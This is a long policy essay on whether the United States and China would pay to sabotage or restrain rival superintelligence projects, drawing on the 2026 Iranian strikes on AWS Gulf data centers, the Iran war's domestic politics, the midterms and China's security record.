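
In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed close enough to damage an AWS site in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company's account of structural damage, lost power and water damage from fighting the fires. A second group of data centers in Bahrain went down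 in April, which took all AWS services based there offline.

AWS divides each country's data centers into three zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, the company described the damage as follows:

| Location | Condition in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| One zone in the Emirates | AWS could not recover the data and resources that customers kept only there |
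| The other two zones in the Emirates | Repairs continuing, with no completion date |
| Bahrain | AWS could not recover anything that customers kept only there, and promised its next update in early 2027 |

The damage in Bahrain was more than the system could withstand, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

The services that ran on these computers recovered much faster. EnterpriseAM, a news service, put its website back online within days by moving to AWS computers in another country and restoring missing data by hand. The delivery companies Careem and Talabat were also working again by then, but the bank ADCB's app was still down. Most AWS customers in Bahrain had moved elsewhere before the second group of data centers failed in April.

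An AI project would probably be harder to restore than the services but easier than the buildings. A website needs only a few servers, which its owner can rent elsewhere in an afternoon, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and that many may not be available anywhere. If copies of the trained model survived elsewhere, though, the developer would lose only computing time.

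Iran's strikes on AWS are weak evidence about what would happen if a state attacked an equal's AI project. AWS could not hit back, and Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment, so it had little additional retaliation to fear. There is also no sign that Iran was trying to stop an AI project.

The Emirati government is already revising its plans for a major AI complex and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to a Reuters report carried in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* gives the planned size of the complex as 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. If the plans go ahead, an attacker would be less likely to succeed than Iran was in March.

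### A weak state, a company and a peer

| Target | Chance that an attack works | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state, such as Syria in 2007 | High | Years, if it has no hidden second program | Little or none |
| Foreign company, such as AWS in the Gulf | High at undefended sites | Days for many services, over six months for buildings | None from the company, but its government may respond |
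| Peer | Uncertain, and lower after each attempt | Probably months | Possibly nuclear |

A government can stop its own companies far more easily than any foreign state can, as the June order to Anthropic showed. The United States could probably use laws and inspectors to stop most of its companies from building superintelligence. China's easiest way to stop an American project may therefore be to persuade Washington to do it.

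### What one state could buy

Delaney puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that China would make Washington back down, and a 42% chance that it would cause a delay whether or not Washington backed down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that delaying a project is easier than ending it.

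A state that wants time to catch up could steal its rival's models instead of sabotaging the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced government from stealing their models. Theft carries less risk of war than sabotage and gives the thief a model of its own. Delaney thinks China might rely on theft to stay close behind, though it has fewer chips to run the stolen models.

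A state that sabotages a rival's AI project might also have to give up or limit its own. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI development in return for an American slowdown.

An attacker could not be sure its rival had stopped, however much it sabotaged the project. A superpower could hide its remaining chips after an attack, as Iran may have done with its uranium, and the attacker would then know less about the project than before.

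## Whether American politics would bear the cost

Each effort to delay an equal rival's AI project would probably gain only months, so the United States would have to pay repeatedly, under presidents who might disagree about whether the delay was worth it. If there were an 85% chance that Washington would carry on after each national election, held every two years, the chance that it was still paying after five elections would be about 44%. A state that can pay alone and has good reason to may therefore still stop.

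### A long record of overpaying

American politicians have complained about their allies' low military spending for most of NATO's history, but the United States has kept paying. In 1971 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, proposed halving the American force of about 300,000 in Europe because the Europeans had become rich enough to defend themselves. The Senate rejected this by 61 votes to 36. In 1984 Senator Sam Nunn proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 troops unless the allies spent more, and lost by 55 to 41. Most senators didn't want to make the kind of threat that Snidal's coercive leader makes.

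In *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, Blankenship (2023) explains why Washington often holds back from pressing its allies to spend more on defense. Allies that can defend themselves have less reason to follow American wishes, so a government that wants influence over them must tolerate some free riding. On this view, influence is a private gain that offsets part of the cost of providing a public good, and it could also offset part of the cost of enforcement against a Chinese AI bid.

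Concern about China has also outlasted changes of government. Jake Sullivan, a Democrat, and Tim Scott, a Republican, described nearly the same aim, a lasting American lead. Presidents of both parties have kept chip controls on China since October 2022, although Trump loosened them for a time. The Commerce Department can tighten these controls by issuing a rule, without a new law, and most of the direct cost falls on a few companies. The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, which voters didn't know about, also continued from Bush to Obama. Enforcement seems to last longest when it costs the public little or is kept secret.

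Public support for American leadership is still fairly high but falling. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,508 adults, taken between November 4 and 12, that asked whether the United States should "be more engaged and take the lead" in the world or be less engaged and react to events. Respondents preferred leading by 57% to 39%, but support for leading was down from 64% a year earlier. When the pollsters reminded people that NATO members must respond if one of them is attacked, 68% wanted the United States to respond with force, down from 76%. The share who called Canada an ally fell from 84% to 73%. Complaints about free riders may have contributed to these declines, but so may trade disputes and the Iran war, and the survey can't separate their effects.

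### A president can start alone

Trump went to war with Iran in February 2026 without a vote in Congress, and Congress has not been able to stop him. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets both chambers of Congress direct a president to withdraw forces without his signature. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that they did so in June for the first time since the law took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has legal force only if Congress sends it to the president to sign or veto. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless", and the White House says the 1973 law is unconstitutional.

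| Date in 2026 | What Congress did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 23 | The Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution that the House had already passed | Trump ignored it |
| July | The House narrowly passed another, and the Senate rejected a similar one | None |
| September 24 | The Senate rejected a House resolution, 49–50 | None |
| After the November elections | The Senate rejected a House resolution, 48–51 | None |

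Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) covers the July votes, and Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* covers the later ones. Oddly, the measure did worse in the Senate after an election that went badly for the war's supporters. One Democrat was absent, recovering from a stroke. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had voted yes in September, told CBS News that the resolution was "just a statement from Congress" and that he preferred to use the funding process (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

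A president who wanted to attack a Chinese data center could therefore probably do so first and argue with Congress afterwards. In the Reagan survey, however, 69% of Americans said that a president should need Congress's approval before "launching a sustained campaign against a country that threatens U.S. interests".

The same freedom lets a president do nothing. Congress can make it harder to sell chips to China, but it can't make an unwilling president order sabotage or a strike. American enforcement would depend heavily on the president's view of the danger, and the presidency changes hands at least every eight years.

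### How the Iran war lost support

Trump was already unpopular when the war began. Michigan Public's *Here's how much the Iran war cost* cites an average of polls that put his approval at 41% and disapproval at 56% on the day of the first strikes. That 15-point gap had grown to 22 points by the end of May. In July, an AP-NORC poll found his approval at 33% and two-thirds of Americans saying the war had not been worthwhile (St. George, 2026, *New poll shows two-thirds of Americans say war with Iran has not*).

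Poll results on the war itself differ considerably depending on the question. The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (2026) and the others from RealClearPolitics.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | For | Against | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Sept. 28–Oct. 4, 5,062 adults | Approve of how Trump "is handling the U.S. military action against Iran"? | 33% | 65% | 37% for in March |
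| Reagan | Nov. 4–12, 2,508 adults | Approve of "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year"? | 45% | 50% | 54% for in June |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Nov. 6–9, 1,705 adults | Approve of "the way President Donald Trump is handling" Iran? | 26% | 62% | |
| Economist/YouGov | Nov. 20–23 | Was the decision "to go to war in Iran" right in hindsight? | 25% | 57% | |

The Reagan and Reuters/Ipsos polls took place at almost the same time, but their results differ by 19 points. The Reagan question mentions neither Trump nor the word "war". Part of the opposition may therefore be to Trump, and a more popular president might keep support for longer.

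Americans also object less to using force than to losing their own soldiers. In the Reagan survey, 55% supported expanding air and naval attacks on Iran without ground troops, including 34% of those who disapproved of the attacks so far. Only 45% supported sending a limited number of ground troops on missions against nuclear facilities, and 34% supported sending a large ground force. Voters might at first expect missile strikes on data centers to kill few Americans, but China, unlike Iran, could bomb American cities.

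In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 points each time American casualties rose tenfold. By that rule, the rise in American deaths in the Iran war from 13 in June to 23 in late October should have lowered support by about 4 points, if the number of wounded rose in proportion. Approval in the Reagan survey fell by 9 points. Fuel prices and the return to fighting after a supposed peace probably explain some of the rest. In the Pew survey, 73% were extremely or very concerned about fuel prices, and 71% about American troops being killed or wounded.

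Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005), a study of opinion during the Iraq war, that Americans tolerate deaths when they expect the war to succeed. By October 2026, 52% of people in the Pew survey had little or no confidence that the administration would achieve its goals in Iran. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in the spring that the goals kept changing, from destroying missiles to freeing Iranians. It also said that American intelligence still estimated Iran to be about a year from a bomb, as it had the previous summer.

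If Gelpi and his colleagues are right, a government could keep support for a long and expensive effort against an AI project by showing progress. Showing progress would be hard even if the effort were working, because the main evidence would be secret and would concern a system that didn't exist yet.

### Paying for the war and for the next one

Congress has more power over a war's funding than over its start. In June, the administration asked Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly to restock the Pentagon (ABC News, *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war*, 2026). Cato Institute's *The Card Congress Can Still Play on the Iran War*, an opinion piece written before the elections, puts the emergency money for the war at $67 billion, on top of a proposed defense budget of $1.5 trillion. It cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the war would cost at least $2 billion a month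 even if the fighting stayed at a low level.

A Pentagon request for $350 billion also stalled in the Senate, where it needs 60 of 100 votes, according to a Reuters report published by the Hindi newspaper Jagran. Opponents of the war would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto of a law ending it, but 41 senators can block extra money for it. Congress can therefore more easily deny money to a long campaign than prevent a short one. Tim Kaine, the Democratic senator who led many of the war-powers votes, says his party is considering using the next funding bill this way.

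The Iran war also used up weapons that the United States might need against China. According to the Stimson Center, American forces fired about half of their long-range stealth cruise missiles and up to 60% of their Patriot interceptors, and will need at least three years to replace the Patriots. The Cato Institute notes that six warships moved from the Pacific to the Middle East and that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, defended delays in arms sales to Taiwan by citing more urgent American needs. Members of both parties have objected to the war because of its effect on deterring China. Alarm about China can therefore be a reason to refuse money for enforcement elsewhere.

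### Wanting limits and paying for them

Americans are worried about AI, and many would accept limits on it. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work with the institute, say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In November 2026, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers.

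None of these polls asked whether Americans would accept higher prices, or risk soldiers' lives, to stop another country's AI project. A person can want superintelligence delayed and still oppose making those sacrifices to stop China. The question behind the 64% also mentions no drawbacks, and people usually support a policy less once they hear about them.

The Iran polls are a rough substitute because they concern a foreign danger that Americans take seriously. In the Reagan survey, 57% rated permanently ending Iran's nuclear weapons program as extremely or very important. But 58% gave the same rating to ending the conflict as quickly as possible, even if the United States did not fully achieve its key goals, and 65% gave it to the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz. These shares add to 180%, so at least 40% of people rated two or more of the aims that highly. When the aims conflict,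 as they have since February, cheaper fuel seems to matter to Americans at least as much as removing the threat.

The comparison may understate support for stopping a rival's AI project, because lasting domination by a rival would be worse than an Iranian bomb. It may also overstate that support, because Americans have feared nuclear weapons for eighty years and have seen what they do, while few have a clear idea of what superintelligence would mean.

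### Industry money and a voluntary accord

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections but disagreed about regulation. Public First, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei helps to fund, favors stricter rules and spent over $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants lighter rules and spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's higher win rate is less impressive because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

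Campaign spending did not always win agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out for state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a group needs far less success to block a law than to pass one. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation can't get through the Senate without 60 votes.

It matters more for restraint that both groups promote AI and that the companies behind them would lose the most from a ban on superintelligence. Even the money for regulation comes mainly from people who want AI development to continue, but more safely.

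Trump, who opposes rules that might slow AI, has preferred agreements that companies can leave. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, again in the official sense of the term. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The companies agreed to watch their own work more carefully, not to stop any of it, so the accord is little evidence of whether Washington would accept the limits on American AI that a rival might demand.

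Some members of Congress want stricter controls on AI. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. Celeste Maloy, a Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear-related risks, and Yassamin Ansari wants to ban superintelligence outright. These proposals mostly concern what American companies may build. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

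### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. The next day, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) listed 54 Senate seats for Democrats and their independent allies and 44 for Republicans, with two races undecided.

The war was one of several causes of the midterm defeat. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* names high prices, the war and worries about corruption, and the president's party usually loses seats at midterms anyway. But the war also raised fuel prices, so voters who blamed prices were partly blaming the war. Future presidents will probably see the result as a warning that expensive enforcement can hurt their party in elections, whatever the war's exact share of the blame.

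Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) lists the new majority's main powers as investigations, spending negotiations, legislation and blocking the president's nominees. About seven in ten voters thought Congress was doing too little to check the president, according to the Associated Press's *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026).

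Passing laws will be harder. Democrats have 54 Senate seats, so they would need six Republicans to pass an AI bill and thirteen to override a veto, and Trump has promised vetoes. Pressure on the companies is more likely. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's remark that the companies would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for subpoenas. It also describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio won partly by appealing to voters' unease about data centers.

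This makes limits on American AI somewhat more likely and a new war less likely. It does little to help a government that hopes the United States will stop China's project, because voters complained about what American companies were doing near their homes and to their jobs. Fewer American data centers would slow American AI but not China's, narrowing the lead both parties say they want.

### Why restraint is harder to sell than victory

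Voters can't see the disasters that a president prevents. Suppose a Chinese bid has a 20% chance of success, and success would do the United States 1,000 units of harm. Stopping the bid then prevents 200 units of harm on average, so a president who stops it by accepting 100 units has made a good decision. But in four cases out of five the bid would have failed anyway, and voters can't tell which case they are in. An opponent who calls the 100 units a waste would usually be right that the bid would have failed, but wrong to conclude that the president made a bad decision.

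Evidence from natural disasters suggests that voters give politicians little credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 of later damage. A serious AI accident could change voters' minds by making the danger visible. The computer attacks of 2026 already seem to have increased their worries, but the first unmistakable disaster caused by superintelligence might come too late for anyone to act on it.

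A government can avoid part of this problem by presenting restraint of a rival as a victory. Chip controls let politicians say that America is ahead, and public comparisons of the two countries' models show that lead every few months. A mutual halt would offer no similar measure of success, and it would require the United States to close its own most valuable projects. Critics already have a simple argument against closing them. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, said that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, soon after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban.

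An agreement that also bound China would answer that objection, but it would have to last. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, a share neither party has held since the 1960s, so it would need votes from both. A president could instead make an agreement without the Senate, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a later president could withdraw from it, as Trump did in 2018.

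## Whether China provides security for others or relies on them

If Washington accepted limits on its own AI, it would need China to do the same, and enforcing limits in other countries would probably take Chinese money and pressure too. China has often benefited from security that other countries paid for, but has sometimes paid for it itself.

In a short 2017 essay, "The Kindleberger Trap", the American political scientist Joseph Nye warned that China might do too little as power moved to it from the United States, leaving nobody to supply the public goods that Washington had been supplying. He took the name from Kindleberger's account of the 1930s and feared a repeat. Most American writers worried instead that China would become strong enough to fight the United States. Nye called China's record mixed, and asked whether American pressure and isolation might turn it into a disruptive free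 rider.

Barack Obama had been blunter in 2014, when he said that the Chinese had been "free riders" for 30 years.

### Peacekeepers and dues

China sends more soldiers and police on UN peacekeeping missions than any other permanent member of the Security Council. At the end of 2024 it had about 1,800 deployed, while the United States had a few dozen. But China's contingent was only about 3% of the total, and Nepal, a far poorer country, had about three times as many people deployed. The UN pays governments roughly $1,400 a month for each soldier, which matters much more to Nepal than to China.

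China's private gains from peacekeeping are experience for its army and goodwill, mostly in Africa. Sometimes it also has investments to protect. In 2015 it sent its first full infantry battalion on a UN mission, to South Sudan, where a Chinese state company was the largest foreign investor in oil. The mission's duties included protecting civilians around oil installations. Two Chinese soldiers died on the mission in July 2016. But China has also kept several hundred peacekeepers in Lebanon, where it has little invested.

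China's share of the UN peacekeeping budget rose from under 2% in 2000 to almost 24% for 2025–27, close to the United States' 26%. On a budget of $5.6 billion, China would owe about $1.3 billion a year, or half a percent of its official military spending. These payments are weak evidence of generosity, because the UN calculates each share from national income and adds a surcharge for permanent members of the Security Council.

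China chooses when to pay its UN dues. Its 2024 payment to the regular budget arrived on December 27, too late for the UN to spend that year. The United States has a worse payment record. By October 2025 it owed about $2.8 billion for peacekeeping, and the UN was preparing to send home about a quarter of its peacekeepers.

### Pirates, Houthis and the Strait of Hormuz

Chinese warships have patrolled off Somalia since the winter of 2008–09, when pirates were seizing merchant ships there. According to China's 2019 defense white paper, China had by then sent more than 100 naval ships, which had escorted over 6,600 merchant ships. China says about half of the merchant ships were foreign. Adding a foreign ship to a convoy costs almost nothing, but China could have turned those ships away and did not. China also protected its own trade and learned to operate far from home, and in 2017 it opened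 its first overseas military base in nearby Djibouti.

China did much less in the Red Sea. The Houthis began attacking merchant ships there in November 2023, and the United States formed a naval coalition against them in December. China did not join, although it had warships in the area. In January 2024 it abstained when the Security Council demanded that the attacks stop. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had privately asked Iran to restrain the Houthis. In March, Bloomberg reported that the Houthis had promised China and Russia safe passage. Days later, a Houthi missile hit the *Huang Pu*, a Chinese-owned tanker.

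Safe passage for its own ships was a private good that cost China far less than making the sea safe for everyone, but it proved unreliable. China also had little to free-ride on, because American and British bombing did not bring the shipping back. Traffic through the Suez Canal was still less than half its normal level at the end of 2024.

China had more to lose in the Strait of Hormuz. About a third of its oil passed through the strait before the Iran war began in February 2026, and it bought more than 80% of Iran's oil exports in 2025. On March 11, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbors and its interference with shipping. Thirteen members voted for it. China and Russia could each have vetoed it but abstained, objecting that the text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes.

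The US Navy escorted merchant ships, and American officials said in August that it had cleared mines from the main shipping lanes. China took no part in either operation. Iran had let through some ships from countries it considered friends, including seven Malaysian ships in April, so governments on good terms with Tehran had a reason not to join.

China could also wait, because it had about a billion barrels of oil in reserve. If it imported 11 million barrels a day and a third of that came through the strait, the reserve could replace everything lost from a full closure for about nine months.

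Calling this free riding is only partly fair. The United States and Israel started the war that led Iran to close the strait, and the American blockade of Iranian ports cut off oil that China wanted to buy. Beijing could reasonably refuse to help fix a problem that others had caused, but it still benefited when the Americans cleared the mines.

When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he spoke of their shared interest in keeping energy flowing through the strait and denying Iran a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention either interest.

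China's main contribution to Gulf security has been diplomatic. In March 2023, Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed in Beijing to restore relations, after earlier talks in Iraq and Oman. China offered no guarantee of protection, so it had no obligation to act when Iran attacked Saudi Arabia three years later.

### Sanctions on North Korea

China is the only country that could put North Korea under severe economic pressure, because it accounts for over 90% of North Korea's trade. China has said for decades that it wants the Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons.

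In 2017, after North Korea tested long-range missiles and its most powerful bomb, China voted for three rounds of UN sanctions that banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and cut its imports of refined fuel. China enforced them well enough that its imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018, by its own customs figures. Its exports to North Korea fell by only a third, and the UN limit on crude oil was about what China was already supplying.

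Enforcement then weakened. UN investigators estimated that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, mostly by transferring it to Chinese barges. That December, China and Russia proposed lifting some of the sanctions. In May 2022 they vetoed new ones, and in March 2024 China abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. When Xi met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in September 2025, China left its usual call for denuclearization out of its published summary.

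The usual explanation is that China fears North Korea's collapse more than its bombs. A collapse could send refugees across a border of about 1,400 kilometers and bring American troops up to it. Suppose ending the nuclear program is worth 60 to China and a collapse would be a loss of 300. A full embargo with a 60% chance of ending the program and a 20% chance of causing a collapse has an expected gain of 36 and an expected loss of 60. Mild sanctions with a 15% chance of ending the program and a 1% chance of causing a collapse have an expected gain of 9 and an expected loss of 3. China should therefore choose mild sanctions, even though it wants the program to end and could do more.

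American pressure probably also influenced China in 2017. Trump was threatening war with North Korea and penalties on Chinese banks that dealt with it. Both threats eased in 2018, when he began meeting Kim, and China's enforcement weakened soon afterwards. That fits Snidal's idea of a coercive leader, who gets contributions only while the threat lasts.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, China is a free rider. It pays the contributions a formula assigns it, often late, and leaves the fighting to others, even on sea routes its economy depends on.

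Chinese officials would say the same record shows that China provides security and rejects coercion. China has promoted non-interference in other countries' affairs since the 1950s and opposes sanctions that the Security Council has not approved. Its peacekeepers usually go where the host government accepts them, and its patrols off Somalia targeted pirates with the Somali government's consent. Supporters of this view can add that American coercion did not reopen the Red Sea and that the Iran war closed Hormuz.

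The claim about principle is hard to reconcile with how China behaves in its own disputes. It punished South Korean companies over an American missile-defense system, and in 2020 it restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China seems willing to coerce other countries over its own interests but reluctant to join a common effort, especially one that Washington leads. If so, it would help to restrain an AI project only when it felt threatened itself.

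If no other state could act, a free-riding China should take on the burden of coercion itself, while a China that objects to coercion on principle should still refuse. North Korea is the closest test, since no other country had China's leverage over it. China applied real pressure for about a year, which counts against the view that it rejects all coercion on principle, but it did much less than it could have.

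### Beijing's AI organization

China has offered to lead on AI through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It proposed the body in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Governments normally still have to ratify such an agreement, and the organization needs staff and a budget.

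The aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They include no limit on what anyone may build and no penalty for building it.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents the body as a step toward making AI an "international public good". Here the phrase means access to AI for poorer countries, whereas the public good at issue in stopping a rival's AI project is safety from AI. Access also isn't a public good in the economists' sense, since China can choose who gets it. So far China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or fewer than ten a year for each country.

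The members would be of limited use for enforcement. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* gives the full list, which includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and every EU country are missing, so China is the only member that makes advanced AI chips. However, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are members, and they are three of the five countries that Washington's November chip rule singles out. Suppliers and smugglers could use such countries to get around an embargo, so their membership in an organization that China leads might help Beijing if it ever wanted to impose one.

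China does not at present provide security for others. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report, says that in a July speech in Shanghai, Xi opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was presumably criticizing American chip controls, but sabotaging another state's AI project would go against the same principles.

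### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry replied on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* gives a fuller version of the reply, in which the ministry also called for AI development to be "open and inclusive".

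Amodei wanted China to cooperate on a slowdown that would also preserve the American lead, and the ministry was rejecting that combination. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted its access to computing power. Her comment supports Nye's worry that isolating China makes it less willing to contribute.

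There is little sign, though, that China would accept a slowdown on better terms. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not called for one, and that the government sees AI as a source of growth and national power. Chinese regulators do take the danger seriously on paper, and the cyberspace regulator's updated safety framework warns that AI could develop beyond human control.

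### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington ten days later. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", in the official American sense, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi's government had founded an organization for global AI governance two months earlier.

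On November 16, VOA relayed a Reuters report that the mechanism for warning of serious incidents was not yet working and that senior officials mostly contacted one another directly. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and their governments described the results differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed in September to call it "super intelligence" | Xinhua's report on Shenzhen calls it "artificial intelligence" |
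| Limits on AI | Trump announced "joint guardrails" | Xi wanted closer "communication and coordination" against safety risks |
| Military use | Treasury Secretary Bessent said that humans must take part in military decisions | Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces |

According to VOA, the military agreement did not appear in any written statement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, then that no "major" operation should begin without a human. The second version would let AI choose targets in a small clash. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments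 published that commitment.

Trump gave no details of the guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that neither government has said what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would start. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

Neither government has promised inspectors, money or action against a third country in these arrangements, and neither has agreed to slow its own companies. An incident channel could still prevent a war over a misunderstanding, and it would be a necessary part of any later agreement. China's behavior in past crises is a reason to doubt that it would use the channel. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had shared a direct telephone line since 2008.

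### If the United States made the bid

China would have the most to lose from an American bid, and history suggests that it will accept heavy losses when it feels threatened. In October 1950, when it had no nuclear weapons, it sent its army into Korea to fight American forces that were approaching its border. By its own count, about 197,000 Chinese soldiers died. China also knows what it is like to be the target, because the United States made plans against its nuclear program in the 1960s.

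But unlike those American troops, an AI project would not be a visible danger close to home. China has never used force to stop a distant weapons program. Its cheapest tool would be a ban on exports of critical minerals, which had already helped to loosen American chip controls in 2025. If China expected to lose 300 from a successful American bid and thought a ban had a 20% chance of making Washington slow down, the ban would be worth up to 60 in lost trade. Beijing could present it as a response to American controls and so maintain its stated opposition to coercion.

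China would be defending itself in this case, and the rest of the world would benefit only if China also stopped its own project. A mineral ban that slowed the United States while Chinese laboratories carried on would only change who was ahead.

### If a third country made the bid

China would be most likely to share the burden of restraint if a third country made the bid, because it could then work with the United States without conceding anything to it. The 2017 sanctions are the precedent. Any such country would need chips from companies that Washington or Beijing can control, so China's help would be essential to an embargo.

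China's willingness to act against an AI project would depend on which country ran it. China would have strong reasons to stop Japan, an American ally and an old enemy. It would have much less reason to press Russia or Pakistan, which it has long supported. If it thought sanctions might topple a friendly government next door, it would probably loosen them, as it did with North Korea. It would also want the Security Council to decide, since its veto would let it limit the pressure.

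### After an accident

An AI accident could change how Beijing sees its own projects as well as others'. The Chinese government already talks about keeping AI under human control, and it can stop its companies more easily than Washington can. An accident might also bring the two governments closer. In September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax". By November, after a series of technology outages in the US, he was saying that AI "may be too super". The outages may not have changed his mind, but the timing suggests that visible harm matters.

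Within a week of the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in March 2011, China suspended approvals of new nuclear power plants. It resumed approvals in October 2012, after safety checks, and did not press other countries to stop building reactors. When Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea in August 2023, China banned all Japanese seafood, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had judged the release safe. The ban cost China little and hurt a rival. After a serious AI accident, Beijing might likewise pause development at home for a year or two and restrict imports of foreign AI, without paying to stop anyone else.
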